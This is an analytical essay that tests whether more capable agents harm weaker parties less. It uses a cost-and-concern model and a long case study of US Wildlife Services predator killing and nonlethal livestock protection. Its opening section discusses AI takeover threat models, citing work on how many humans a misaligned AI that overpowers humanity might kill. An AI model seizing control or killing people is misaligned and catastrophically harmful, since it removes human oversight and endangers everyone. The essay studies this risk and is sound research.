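# Do more capable agents do less harm to weaker parties?

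## The claim that stronger agents do less harm, and how to test it

The capability claim is that an agent does less harm to those who cannot resist it as it gains more ways to reach its goals and needs fewer resources to use them. An agent is anything that pursues goals and chooses among methods, such as a farmer, a fishing company, a government agency or an AI system. Its capability is the range of things it can do and how few resources it needs to do them. Its option set is all the methods it could use to reach a given goal. A weaker party is a being that cannot stop or punish the agent whose actions affect it, and wild animals are the clearest example. A sheep farmer who loses lambs to foxes can shoot the foxes, poison them, fence the field or keep a guard dog, and the foxes can do nothing about the choice.

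The claim rests on the idea that people often do harm because the harmless option is too expensive or hasn't been invented yet. A farmer who owns a rifle but can't afford a fence will shoot foxes. If fences become cheap, the farmer may build one and let the foxes live. By the same reasoning, an agent that could do almost anything with almost no effort or expense would have very little reason to hurt anyone, provided it had even a slight preference not to.

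The claim matters in the debate on AI because some researchers expect systems that could overpower humanity, and it affects how many people they would expect to survive a takeover. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, rates mass death as more likely if the AIs are less powerful, because they would find it harder to win without killing. If the claim is true even of an AI that does not care about people, its power gives them some protection. If it is true only of an AI that cares a little, the outcome for people depends almost entirely on whether the AI has that small amount of care.

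How much harm an agent does is a separate question from how likely conflict is. According to Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, it is "generally agreed" that the risk from AIs working against their developers grows as the AIs improve. This is compatible with stronger agents doing less harm, since a stronger agent may be more likely to get its way but may cause fewer deaths in the process.

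Less killing is also different from less suffering. *Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering*, a 2026 essay on artificial superintelligence, argues for a version of the claim by comparison with how people use animals. People keep animals for meat and leather because they cannot yet make these things from scratch at the same scale and price, and the essay argues that a more capable civilisation would stop using animals. But the most capable AI in the essay also kills everybody, and the essay counts it as a gain that it does so quickly. Anyone who cares about deaths would judge that outcome differently. The essay's animals are also useful to people, while the foxes are merely in the way, so we have to hope that avoiding them comes to take little effort.

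### Three versions of the claim

An agent can become more capable by gaining new methods, by needing fewer resources to use the methods it has, or by having more resources. The claim that stronger agents do less harm has a version for each of these, and one version can be true while another is false.

The case for more options is that many conflicts exist only because of limits on what people can currently build. *Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts*, a paper on safety rules for experiments, argues that engineering can ease a clash of values when the values "do not conflict as such". For example, keeping sheep doesn't require killing foxes, only some way of keeping them away from the lambs.

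New options can also increase harm. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) lists six ways in which technology changes moral beliefs and practices, and it treats adding options and changing costs as separate mechanisms. In one example of added options, the car allowed people to attend one friend's birthday and another's retirement party on the same day, so they no longer had to let one friend down. In another, nuclear weapons made decisions in war graver. Danaher and Sætra also note that new options for some people can come at the expense of others, as when low bridges on Long Island kept buses, and so people without cars, away from the public beaches.

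In the simplest version of the claim, a stronger agent has the same methods as a weaker one but needs fewer resources to use them, by the same factor for every method. This is also the only version that a short proof can settle.

More wealth enlarges an agent's budget without changing prices. *What Do We Have to Lose?* describes moral overload, which is having more obligations than one has the means to meet. Its example is a man who believes he must join a protest in the United States but cannot afford the flight. However strong his conviction, he needs money for the ticket, just as a farmer who would like a fence needs money to buy one. Wealth also matters because a sum that hurts a poor farmer hardly troubles a rich one, who may then give it up more readily for the sake of a fox.

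### A model of the choice

Suppose an agent has several methods for reaching one goal. Method i costs the agent c_i and does h_i units of harm to others. The agent picks the method with the lowest value of

c_i + w·h_i

where w, the weight of concern, is how much of its own cost the agent will bear to avoid one unit of harm. With w = 1, the agent will pay up to one unit of cost to prevent one unit of harm. With w = 0 it will pay nothing.

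The economist Francis Edgeworth used such a weight in 1881. He added another person's utility, multiplied by a coefficient of "effective sympathy", to an agent's own (Baccini, 2025, *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*). Edgeworth had in mind employers and workers who could not settle a bargain, but he came close to the capability claim in suggesting that a small motive can decide the matter once the large ones cancel out. Near the point where the two sides' self-interests do so, he wrote, "the tender power of sympathy and right would become appreciable".

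Now suppose the resources each method requires fall by the same factor k, so that method i requires c_i/k. The agent picks the method with the lowest c_i/k + w·h_i. Multiplying all of these values by k does not change which is lowest, so the agent makes the same choice as if it were minimizing c_i + (k·w)·h_i. Dividing the required resources by k therefore has the same effect on the choice as making the agent care k times as much about harm.

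An agent that cares more never switches to a more harmful method. To see this, suppose that at weight w it picks a method with cost a and harm p, and that at a larger weight v it picks a method with cost b and harm q. Each method was the best at its own weight, so

a + w·p ≤ b + w·q

b + v·q ≤ a + v·p

Adding the two lines cancels the costs and leaves (v − w)(q − p) ≤ 0. Since v is larger than w, q cannot be larger than p. So harm cannot rise when all costs fall together, and it may well fall if w is above zero.

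Take a farmer for whom killing the foxes costs 10 and does 1 unit of harm, while sparing them costs 12 and does none.

| Costs fall by a factor of | Killing, w = 1 | Sparing, w = 1 | Choice if w = 1 | Choice if w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 12 | kill | kill |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | either | kill |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3 | spare | kill |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.12 | spare | kill |

The farmer with w = 1 kills the foxes until k passes 2, then spares them. The farmer with w = 0 compares 10/k with 12/k. The first is smaller at every k, so this farmer always kills the foxes, however small both numbers get.

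In general, the switch comes when k passes 2/w. A farmer with w = 0.01 switches when costs have fallen 200-fold, and one with w at a millionth switches when they have fallen two-million-fold. The best result for the claim is that any concern above zero is eventually enough, though the smaller the concern, the further costs must fall.

The same algebra covers wealth if we make the common assumption that the value of an extra unit of money is inversely proportional to how much one already has. Doubling the farmer's wealth then has about the same effect as halving every price, as long as the sums are small relative to that wealth. A poor farmer's choice is limited by their budget, since someone with 11 cannot pay 12, whatever their w.

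### How the claim fails

The proof assumes a fixed list of methods, a goal the agent will pursue in any case, one common factor k and a constant w. Real growth in capability tends to violate all four assumptions.

A new method can increase harm even if the agent cares about harm as much as before. Suppose an agent weights harm at w = 1, and its only method costs 10 and does 3 units of harm, for a total of 13. Someone then invents a method that costs 5 and does 6 units of harm, for a total of 11. The agent adopts it and harm doubles, because the 5 it saves outweighs the 3 extra units of harm. An agent with w = 2 would have kept the old method, which would total 16 against 17 for the new one. If all costs then fall by more than a factor of 5/3, the agent with w = 1 goes back to the old method. Harm can therefore rise as capability grows and fall later, and data that end too early would show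 only the rise.

The cost of killing can also fall faster than the cost of sparing. The agent's choice depends on the gap between the two costs, which narrows if both fall by the same factor but may widen if they fall by different factors. If killing falls from 10 to 1 and sparing only from 12 to 4, the gap grows from 2 to 3, and the farmer with w = 1 still kills even though both methods cost far less than before. Danaher and Sætra give a human parallel in anonymous online comment, which made it drastically easier to insult people. However, once sparing costs less than w times the harm it avoids, here less than 1, the agent spares the foxes even if killing is free. This limit disappears if the agent gains more from killing than it spends, through fur, meat or the pleasure of the hunt, because the cost of killing is then below zero.

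Total harm also depends on how much an agent does. If an agent halves the harm of each act but performs three times as many acts, total harm goes up by half. Danaher and Sætra mention the argument that washing machines raised expected standards of cleanliness and so led to more washing. Lower costs also make new projects worth starting. Suppose a farmer could graze sheep on a new field, worth 8, where foxes live. At the original costs, with w = 1, killing the foxes comes to 11 and sparing them to 12, so the farmer leaves the field alone and no fox dies. If costs fall by a factor of k = 1.6, killing comes to 7.25 and sparing to 7.5. Both are now below 8, so the farmer uses the field and kills the foxes, because that is cheaper. The foxes are safe again only when k passes 2. With w = 0, the farmer kills them at any k above 1.25.

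Finally, w can change. In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) had people choose between saving a mouse's life and taking money, either alone or as traders in a market. People were more willing to let the mouse die when they were trading. In the model's terms, someone who turns down ten euros to keep the mouse alive has a w of at least ten euros per mouse, and trading lowered w for some people. This counts against the claim, because people have gained much of their capability through markets. The agent's behavior depends on the product k·w. If costs fall tenfold while w falls to a twentieth, the agent behaves as if costs had stayed the same and w had halved.

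### Indifference and private cost

An indifferent agent (w = 0) does not seek harm and does not use resources to avoid it. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI "truly indifferent to humanity" would destroy all sentient life that began on Earth. The model supports a narrower conclusion, that an indifferent agent spares others only when doing so takes the fewest resources. Whether stronger indifferent agents do less harm therefore depends on which methods take the fewest resources. The mathematics does not guarantee that the gentle method will, or that it will continue to.

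Much harm involves no conflict. By-product harm is harm that follows from an agent's other activity, as when a builder clears a wood and kills dormice that were causing no trouble. A bystander is a weaker party harmed by an action that was not aimed at it, such as a badger caught in a snare meant for foxes. Better ways of dealing with pests don't help the dormice. Somebody has to look for them before they can be spared, and an indifferent builder has no reason to look.

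If the gentle method costs less than the harmful one, then under the model every agent should choose it, whether or not they care about the animals. If people who don't want the animals dead still reject it, the explanation must be error, habit or a gap between private and full cost.

Error is a plausible explanation here. *Animal Welfare in Predator Control*, a review of European practice on land and at sea, reports a lack of scientific evidence that many control methods work. Killing predators can even make things worse, because it can disrupt their social structure so that others move in and start taking livestock. A farmer who believes that shooting works and fencing does not may be wrong about both without being indifferent to the animals.

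Habit explains the harm that an agent knows how to avoid but never gets round to avoiding. Redwood Research observes in its notes on takeover that people and organisations "basically never do a good job" on very small, very cheap priorities that are unlike the rest of what they do, partly because of transaction costs. Finding a supplier and learning a new method take time, which may be worth more than the saving.

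Private cost is the part of a method's cost that falls on the person who chooses it, after subsidies and costs borne by others. Suppose killing foxes costs 20, of which a public agency pays 15, and a fence costs 12, all paid by the farmer. Counting the harm at w = 1 adds 1 to the cost of killing. Society's total is then 21 for killing and 12 for sparing, while the farmer's is 6 for killing and 12 for sparing. The farmer may be fond of foxes and still, without making any mistake, call the agency. Some costs are also missed because they come later. Danaher and Sætra suggest, as a hypothesis worth exploring, that technology tends to lower the upfront cost of a choice while raising later or unnoticed costs, as it did with carbon-based transport. The choice may also be set by law. *Assessing Animal Welfare Impacts in the Management of European Rabbits* notes that landowners in Britain may have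 a legal duty to kill or otherwise control rabbits, rats, moles and certain other species, in which case the killing reveals little about the landowner's w.

### What wild animals can show about other agents

People and wild animals make a good test because the gap in power between them is large and long-standing, and because people have kept records of budgets, prices and carcass counts while becoming more capable in all three ways.

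Such cases can refute the claim more firmly than they can support it. If people who care somewhat about animals gained cheaper methods and killed more, then capability alone does not reduce harm. If they killed less, lower costs and greater concern for animals would explain the change equally well, because dividing every cost by k has the same effect on choices as multiplying w by k. For example, a farmer may kill fewer foxes because fencing became cheaper or because he came to like foxes, and his choices alone don't show which. Distinguishing the two explanations requires evidence about both prices and attitudes over the same years.

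The larger difficulty is that most people care about some animals, and a trapper who cares about none still lives among neighbours, voters and judges who do. If that trapper turns to a gentler method, the cause may be other people's concern, and the case would then be weak evidence about an agent that answers to nobody. Cases involving animals that hardly anyone minds killing, above all rats, are a closer test of how an indifferent agent would act. Human error is also an imperfect guide, because a more careful agent would overlook fewer cheap methods, both gentle and cruel.

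### What each case must record

A case can test the claim only if its record answers these questions:

- Which methods, lethal and nonlethal, could the agent have used at the time, and did they work?
- What did each method cost in full, including costs that came later?
- Who paid, and how much of the cost fell on the person who chose?
- What did the agent do, and on what scale?
- How many animals died or suffered, bystanders included?
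- What changed the choice, if anything did: a price, a new method, a law, public pressure?

This partly overlaps with the seven principles for ethical wildlife control that Dubois and colleagues proposed in 2017, which *Mitigating Human Impacts on Wild Animal Welfare* summarises. Under those principles, managers should change the human practices behind a problem where they can, show that control is necessary, set measurable goals, and harm as few animals as possible, as mildly as possible. The principles are advice on how to choose, and none of them covers who pays, which decided the outcome in the example of the subsidised farmer.

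Figures that compare the price of a fence with the price of a rifle are hard to find. Published figures tend to give total damage instead. *Assessing Animal Welfare Impacts in the Management of European Rabbits*, for example, cites figures showing that predators cost livestock farmers in South Africa US$171 million a year, and that losses to coyotes in the United States came to US$40 million.

Before counting harm, we have to decide whether every victim counts equally. Edgeworth wrote in 1877 that, under sound utilitarianism, a gorilla was never meant to count for one. He weighted each being's happiness by its supposed place in evolution, then applied the same scale to human races, sexes and classes. Baccini argues that a eugenic agenda shaped this reasoning from the start. It is safer to let h be the number of animals killed or hurt and put any discount for being a fox in a separate weight,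 w, where readers can see it.

Nonlethal methods usually do some harm. Foxes can die in fights with guard animals or injure themselves on fences, according to *The Animal Welfare Consequences and Moral Implications*, a study of fox control, and all fertility control harms animals' welfare to some extent, according to *Is Wildlife Fertility Control Always Humane?*. Lethal methods also differ in how much suffering they cause. The fox study rates the suffering from a shot to the head as mild and brief, and ranks snares, leghold traps and bait laced with sodium fluoroacetate among the worst methods. A farmer who switches from snares to a rifle and kills just as many foxes therefore still reduces suffering.

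## The American wildlife control agency since 1915

Wildlife Services is the branch of the US Department of Agriculture that deals with wild animals when they eat livestock or crops, damage property or get in the way of aircraft. Its staff put up electric fences and scare birds off runways. They also shoot, trap and poison animals, and in the 2025 fiscal year, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025, they killed about 2.83 million. The Center for Biological Diversity (2016), a conservation group that campaigns against the killing, dates the federal programme to 1915. For more than a century, then, one agent has dealt with the same coyotes and the same sheep while gaining new methods, which makes it a good test of the capability claim. It also publishes its own counts, and has done so every year since 1996, according to APHIS's *Program Data Reports*. (APHIS is the Animal and Plant Health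 Inspection Service, to which Wildlife Services belongs.)

### Poison and the order against it

In 1915 Congress set aside $125,000 for killing wolves, coyotes and other predators on public land. Government hunters used rifles, steel traps and strychnine, a poison that kills through convulsions. By the 1930s they and private hunters had nearly wiped out wolves in the American West. Coyotes were much harder to get rid of and became the main target.

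Over the next few decades the programme gained several cheaper ways to kill them. One was Compound 1080, or sodium fluoroacetate, which the fox study described earlier ranks among the worst methods for the animal. It is so potent that staff expected one injected horse carcass, left out for the winter, to kill coyotes over about 36 square miles. Another was the "coyote getter", a baited tube that fired cyanide into the mouth of any animal that pulled on it. Around 1970 the agency replaced the explosive cartridge with a spring in a new version, the M-44. Gunners also shot coyotes from light aircraft.

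All of this made killing cheaper, but it didn't make it cheaper to keep coyotes away from sheep. It also killed eagles, badgers, foxes and farm dogs that weren't targets, because a poisoned carcass kills whatever eats it.

In 1964 a board under the zoologist A. Starker Leopold reviewed the programme for the Interior Department, which then ran it. Its report, *Predator and Rodent Control in the United States*, concluded that the government killed far more animals than the damage justified, and that the killing had become an end in itself. Federal hunters had killed about 90,000 coyotes in 1963.

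A second committee, under the ecologist Stanley Cain, published *Predator Control—1971* in January 1972. It called for an end to the use of the poisons. It also compared the livestock industry's financial contributions to a gyroscope that kept the programme aimed at reducing predators in general, regardless of what any particular predator had done. The committee recommended that Congress and the state legislatures supply all the funds.

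Within weeks, in February 1972, President Nixon issued an executive order that barred poisoning predators on federal land and in federal programmes, except in emergencies. In March the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cancelled the registrations that had made strychnine, cyanide and 1080 legal for killing predators. The poisons were still cheap and ranchers still wanted them, but dozens of eagles had died in Wyoming the year before, some of them from poison, and many people who didn't raise sheep were angry. In the terms of the model, their concern for the animals now counted in a choice that ranchers and hunters had been making between themselves.

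President Ford relaxed the order to allow cyanide for experiments in 1975 and for ordinary use in 1976, and President Reagan revoked the rest of it in 1982. Poisoned carcasses never returned to use. In 1985 the EPA allowed 1080 again, but only in a collar that a sheep wears around its throat, so that the poison mainly reaches coyotes that bite the collar.

Shooting from aircraft took over much of the work. Project Coyote's *Wildlife Services 2023 Killing Report* (2024) breaks down that year's coyote deaths by method:

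| Method | Coyotes killed in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Shooting from aircraft | 34,080 |
| Neck snares | 11,301 |
| Other firearms | 10,529 |
| M-44 cyanide devices | 6,148 |
| Traps | 4,778 |

The agency's yearly kill is perhaps a quarter lower than in 1963, and the actual drop is probably larger, because many coyotes that ate poison died where nobody counted them. Animals the agency wasn't targeting benefited more, because a gunner can see what he is aiming at, while a poisoned carcass harms any animal that feeds on it. Gunners still make mistakes. The agency accidentally killed two protected wolves in Oregon in 2025, according to OPB's *Federal agency accidentally killed 2 protected Oregon wolves last year* (2026).

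Aircraft have also become cheaper for the agency. The National Wildlife Services Advisory Committee (2024), which advises the Secretary of Agriculture, expected the agency to have received 39 helicopters from the armed forces by the end of fiscal 2025, 24 of them free and 15 at $180,000 each, though the agency has to pay to modify them. The committee also reports that staff use drones to chase predators away from livestock and to deliver pesticides. A drone can therefore make it cheaper both to spare animals and to kill them, and its effect on them depends on how the agency uses it.

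### What the yearly totals count

Wildlife Services defends its record by saying it kills only a small share of the animals it encounters, by which it means animals that were causing damage or threatening to. In a statement to NPR, carried in Michigan Public's *'That's a bloodbath'* (2024), it put the share for 2023 at 5.14%. For fiscal 2025, APHIS reported that staff encountered 28.1 million animals, dispersed 89.7% of them unharmed and killed 10.1%.

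A few species make up most of the deaths. Coyotes, starlings, feral hogs and pigeons accounted for over 75% of the animals killed in 2024 (Torrella, *The US government’s war on wildlife, explained in 3 charts*, 2025). Starlings and native blackbirds alone made up 71% of the total in 2019 (APHIS, *USDA Wildlife Services Posts FY2019 Data on Damage Management Actions*, 2020) and 56% in 2020 (APHIS, *USDA Wildlife Services Posts FY2020 Data on Management Actions and Funding Sources*). In 2021, staff killed more than a million starlings (APHIS, *USDA Wildlife Services Posts Fiscal Year 2021 Data on Management Actions*, 2022).

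| Fiscal year | Encountered | Killed | Share killed | Native animals killed | Source for totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | – | 2.7 million | – | – | Center for Biological Diversity |
| 2015 | – | 3.2 million | – | – | Center for Biological Diversity |
| 2019 | over 31 million | 2.2 million | 7% | about 1.2 million | APHIS |
| 2020 | 22.5 million | 1.5 million | 6.7% | 433,192 | APHIS |
| 2021 | 26.6 million | 1.76 million | 6.6% | 404,565 | APHIS |
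| 2023 | about 28 million | 1.45 million | 5.1% | about 375,000 | Michigan Public |
| 2024 | – | nearly 2 million | – | about 375,000 | Torrella |
| 2025 | 28.1 million | 2.83 million | 10.1% | 375,616 | APHIS |

The share killed is a poor measure of how gentle the agency is, because it depends heavily on how many birds staff scare off. Staff work at about 800 airports and at many feedlots, and scaring one big flock off a runway can add thousands of animals to the number dispersed. In 2020 they scared off about 10 million starlings and blackbirds. If they had scared off another 5 million, the share killed that year would have dropped from 6.7% to about 5.5% with the same number of deaths.

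The average also hides large differences between species:

| Animal | Dispersed or relocated | Killed | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-crested cormorants at fish farms, 2023–24 | 277,335 | 2,521 | 1% |
| Starlings and blackbirds, 2020 | about 10 million | 844,732 | 8% |
| Ravens, 2023 | 99,002 | 16,192 | 14% |
| Black vultures, 2023 | 57,087 | 13,665 | 19% |
| Black bears, 2020 | 770 | 449 | 37% |

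The figures for cormorants, ravens and vultures come from the National Wildlife Services Advisory Committee, and the rest from APHIS. In its announcements, the agency gives the number of coyotes killed, usually above 60,000 a year, but not the number dispersed. The overall figure mostly reflects flocks of birds, so the agency's treatment of predators has to be judged from the predator figures alone.

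Changes in the total are also a poor measure of the agency's restraint. Deaths of native animals fell by about two thirds between 2019 and 2020, but nearly all of the drop was in blackbirds. If we exclude the blackbirds and their relatives that federal rules let people kill to protect crops, native deaths rose from 358,195 to 386,102. Similarly, the share killed doubled between 2023 and 2025 because deaths of invasive species rose from about 1.08 million to 2.46 million, while native deaths stayed flat.

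APHIS stresses that invasive species made up 86.7% of the animals killed in 2025, and that removing them can help native ecosystems. Some of the killing is indeed done to protect other animals. The agency removes brown tree snakes on Guam, and it has killed tens of thousands of native pikeminnow a year to protect threatened salmon. But the deaths of invasive animals still count as harm, because a starling doesn't suffer less for being invasive. The agency often kills starlings with a poison that damages the heart and kidneys and takes hours to work, as Torrella describes.

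The agency does not count every animal it kills. In 2020 its staff destroyed more than 54,000 burrows and dens, mostly of prairie dogs, and spread rodent poison over 8,550 acres. The agency lists that work in burrows and acres, and nobody knows how many animals were underground.

The agency counts the animals it kills by mistake. It reported 2,544 native animals in 2019, 2,693 in 2020 and 2,746 in 2021. Common Dreams (2017) gives 2,790 for 2016, and the Center for Biological Diversity gives more than 2,458 for 2025. In 2023 the agency accidentally killed 658 river otters, more than any other species. APHIS says that over 99.8% of the animals killed were the intended targets, but the mass poisoning of starlings raises that percentage. The agency has rules meant to spare other animals, such as padded jaws on foothold traps and triggers that light animals do not set off, but the number of accidental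 deaths has hardly changed since 2016. In National Geographic's *U.S. government agency accidentally killed almost 3,000 animals in 2021*, the agency says it releases or relocates four out of five accidental captures unharmed. Collette Adkins of the Center for Biological Diversity replied that a trapped animal may only seem unharmed because of adrenaline.

### The cyanide device

The M-44 killed fewer animals when the agency lost it as a method. The device is a spring-loaded tube staked into the ground with bait on top. When a coyote tugs at the bait, the spring shoots sodium cyanide into its mouth, killing it within one to five minutes. The M-44 killed 7,691 animals in 2020, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Endangers Wild Animals by Authorising Lethal Cyanide Bombs* (2026). Predator Defense's *2024 USDA Wildlife Services M-44 Kills* lists 4,664 for 2024, including 4,462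 coyotes and 47 animals the agency had not meant to kill. The number for 2025 was 202, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *“Cyanide Bombs” Killed Dramatically Less Wildlife in 2025, Data Shows* (2026).

The Bureau of Land Management's ban on M-44s could not have cut deaths by 96%, because less than 1% of the M-44s in use in 2022 were on the bureau's land. *Discontinuing the use of M-44 Devices that Deliver Sodium Cyanide*, the 2024 bulletin that told the bureau's staff about the ban, reports that figure. The bureau, which manages 245 million acres of public land, mostly in the West, had agreed on the ban with Wildlife Services in November 2023.

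Congress, which controls the agency's money, is the more likely cause. Predator Defense (2024), a group that campaigns against M-44s, reports in a petition that Agriculture Secretary Tom Vilsack told members of Congress that the 2024 appropriations bill prohibited the devices. The timing fits, because the bill became law in March 2024, almost halfway through the fiscal year, so 2025 was the first full year under it. But this doesn't explain why there were still 202 deaths in 2025.

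Officials turned against the M-44 largely because of what it did to people and their pets. In 2017 a 14-year-old boy in Idaho, Canyon Mansfield, set one off on a hill behind his home. He survived, but his dog died. His family sued, and in 2020 the agency admitted negligence and settled for $38,500. The bureau's bulletin cites the accident, along with the lasting injuries of a visitor to its land. Coyotes made up about 96% of the deaths in 2024, but much of the campaign's influence came from victims whose families could sue, testify and vote.

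The total number of native animals killed stayed near 375,000, but the M-44 caused only about 1% of those deaths, so coyote deaths are a better test of whether the agency switched to other methods. The agency killed 68,562 coyotes in 2023, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *375,000 Native Animals Killed by Federal Program in 2023* (2024), and 61,266 in 2025. Excluding M-44 deaths, the toll went from about 62,400 to between 61,064 and 61,266. There is therefore no sign that the agency made up the difference with helicopters and snares, and the ban may have saved several thousand coyotes a year. The evidence is weak, though, because the agency killed only about 62,000 coyotes in both 2019 and 2020, when it was still using the device freely, so the toll can change by that much for other reasons.

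The ban on public land has since ended. In April 2026 the bureau and Wildlife Services signed a new agreement, the Bureau of Land Management's *Master Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), which runs until September 2031. Wildlife Services now has to notify the local office before it uses M-44s, and the office has 72 hours to reply. Few of the devices were ever on that land, so the decision in Congress matters far more. Language accompanying the House spending bill for 2027 directs the agency to "fully integrate" M-44s into its work, according to the Humane World Action Fund (2026). Agency scientists are meanwhile looking for replacement poisons that they hope will be more humane than cyanide and less dangerous to other animals.

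### Killing where nobody recorded a loss

Wildlife Services told NPR that, except for invasive species, its staff kill only animals that attack livestock or cause damage. NPR reporters Chiara Eisner and Nick McMillan checked this against thousands of the agency's Montana work orders from June 2019 to June 2022, which they obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

NPR looked for properties where staff had recorded no livestock killed or injured by wildlife, and left out cases where staff had logged a disease threat. The agency had killed 10,976 animals on the remaining properties, most of them coyotes, according to NPR's notes on its method. At one location staff killed 318 coyotes, and the files contain no report of a coyote killing livestock there during the three years covered. Shooting from helicopters was the most common method. Crews shot an average of six coyotes per successful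 flight, and one crew shot 61 in under four hours.

The agency refused to be interviewed. It said in a written answer that it resolves most conflicts without killing, that most of the animals it does kill are invasive, and that its methods are "biologically sound" and do not harm sustainable wildlife populations. The answer addresses national totals and the survival of species, but it does not explain the agency's treatment of the Montana coyotes.

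A better defence is that the killing was preventive. The work orders did record a "threat" from these animals, and waiting for the first dead lamb would be too late to prevent the loss. Carter Niemeyer, who spent 26 years with the agency, also described the practice as preventive, though he did not approve of it. He said staff shot a wolf or coyote "because it might kill a sheep or a calf next spring." The lack of recorded losses could also mean that the killing worked. The files cannot show whether it did, because that would require a comparison with similar ranches where nobody shot the coyotes. Judges in Idaho and California have required the agency to produce evidence that its methods work before it continues killing coyotes and cougars in those states.

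The agency killed 71 wolves at five locations where wolves had harmed 61 cattle and sheep. NPR described this as killing 6% of Montana's wolves over 0.002% of its livestock, but it got the second figure by dividing the losses at those five locations by all the cattle and sheep in the state. Comparing 71 wolves with 61 cattle and sheep is fairer, and still reflects badly on the agency. Even the 61 may be too high because, as Torrella notes, the government compensates ranchers for animals that wolves kill, which gives them a reason to blame wolves.

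Even if the agency is right about the danger, its records show very little concern for coyotes, because staff killed hundreds of them on one property to prevent losses that had not yet happened. As helicopters became cheaper to acquire, preventive killing on that scale became easier to afford.

### Who pays

In fiscal 2025 Wildlife Services received about $138.3 million from Congress and $124.5 million from what it calls cooperators, which include other agencies, counties, businesses and livestock groups. It spent about a third of its budget protecting agriculture. Airports pay for the work staff do there. Some livestock organisations contribute to the programme, but an individual rancher pays no fee when staff come to the property, according to Michigan Public.

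This is almost exactly the case of the subsidised farmer. A rancher can have a coyote shot by making a phone call, but usually has to buy and look after a fence or a guard dog. Andrew Bardwell, who manages a 35,000-acre ranch in Montana, said he was proud that bears liked the land and didn't want to get rid of them all. He keeps a rifle in his truck, but when a grizzly seems to have injured a cow he calls the agency. Without that option, the work "would get incredibly expensive", he told Eisner and McMillan in *NPR's investigations team looks into USDA's Wildlife Services which kills wild animals*.

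The government has also begun to pay for nonlethal methods. Congress gave the agency $1.38 million for this work in each of 2020 and 2021, $2.5 million in 2022 and $4.5 million in 2023, according to APHIS (2024), and another $4.5 million in 2024. NPR reported that nonlethal work had received under 2% of the agency's wildlife management budget over five years, but it relied on an email in which the agency gave the five-year total as $4.5 million. The yearly sums add up to more than $14 million. In 2023 the programme made up 1.6% of the total budget, or 5.7% of the money for protecting agriculture. The agency does not track spending by method, so it may spend an unknown additional amount on fences and scaring devices.

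The number of coyotes the agency killed rose from about 62,700 in 2020 to 68,562 in 2023, while its nonlethal budget more than tripled. The nonlethal programme is so small that it could be working well on the ranches it reaches without visibly changing the national total. Some ranchers, including Bardwell, said they had tried nonlethal methods without success, but field trials of guard dogs and fladry (flags hung along a fence) are better evidence of whether these methods work than anyone's recollection.

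Ranchers pay for nonlethal protection such as fences and dogs even though the government kills predators for them free of charge. Sheep and goat producers reported spending about $51.4 million on nonlethal methods in a federal survey that APHIS cites, more than eleven times the most Congress has given the agency for such work in one year.

The livestock industry argues that the public gets good value. The American Sheep Industry Association (2024) cites analyses in which each dollar the agency spends on protecting livestock saves producers between $2 and $7. If that is correct, control is financially worthwhile. But the savings are measured against doing nothing, so we can't tell from them whether the same dollar spent on a fence would have saved as much. They also have little bearing on what ranchers ask for, since ranchers don't pay for the control.

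*Carnivore–Livestock Conflicts* (2006), by the ecologist Kim Murray Berger, tested whether predator control had sustained the sheep industry. From 1939 to 1998, the government spent about $1.6 billion on predator control, adjusted for inflation, but the number of sheep in the country still fell by more than 80%. In Berger's regression analysis, the price of hay, the wages of ranch workers and the price of lamb best predicted sheep numbers, while predator control explained little. Sheep numbers also fell about as much in eastern states as in the West, even during decades when those eastern states had no coyotes.

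Berger's study undermines the claim that sheep farming depended on predator control. High hay prices and low lamb prices were the larger threat, and shooting coyotes could not change either. But a correlation over 60 years does not prove that control was useless. Sheep might have declined faster without it, and a single ranch can lose many lambs to one coyote even if coyotes do not determine how the industry fares. Under the funding arrangement that the Cain committee had criticised in 1972, ranchers had little reason to ask whether the money would have done more good elsewhere.

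## Protecting livestock from predators without killing them

Farmers can protect sheep and cattle without killing predators by using dogs, fences, flags, riders, lights and collars. On a group of South African farms, these methods cost less than half as much as killing predators, once livestock losses are included. Yet most of those farmers later went back to some killing. Under the model, even a farmer who doesn't care about jackals should have chosen the cheaper method. In other places protection costs more than it saves, and farmers who refuse it there are making the right financial choice.

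### How the methods work and how they fail

A guard dog lives with the flock, barks at intruders and marks the area with its scent. On one ranch in Patagonia, 20 dogs protect 18,000 sheep from pumas, according to Sierra Club's *The Puma Population in Patagonia Is Booming. Now What?*. *Predator control should not be a shot in the dark* (Treves, Krofel and McManus, 2016) describes a French study in which five or more dogs combined with night pens stopped almost all wolf attacks on sheep, though neither measure worked alone. Results vary with the dog's breed, training and care. In spring, dogs can provoke attacks, because wolves with pups are aggressive towards strange dogs.

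Fladry is a line of red or orange flags that hangs about half a metre above the ground. Some ranchers electrify the line. Wolves are reluctant to cross fladry, but coyotes and black bears are not. It also has to hang at the right height. *Adaptive use of nonlethal strategies for minimizing wolf–sheep conflict in Idaho* (Stone, Breck and colleagues, 2017) mentions a sheep producer who hung it too high, so wolves walked underneath and kept killing.

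An electric fence gives a predator a shock that it remembers. *How long do anti-predator interventions remain effective?* (Khorozyan and Waltert, 2019) gives a minimum of 2,400 volts for coyotes and 4,500 to 5,000 for big cats. The least effective fences in the review had too little voltage or an open gate.

Range riders patrol cattle on open land that is too expensive to fence. Their presence deters predators, and some also handle the cattle to encourage the herd to stay together. They protect only the animals they are near. In a Utah study, herders had a modest effect, which shrank further because they were busy with other jobs such as mending fences.

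Foxlights, a commercial brand of lamp, flash at random after dark to make it look as if a person is moving about. Predators can learn that the lights are harmless and stop responding to them, which biologists call habituation. It also makes sirens and other noises less effective.

A protective collar is a band of epoxy and metal mesh around a sheep's neck, where many predators bite to kill. Khorozyan and Waltert expect collars to work against cats but not against wild dogs, which attack from behind and the side.

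### Eleven farms in South Africa

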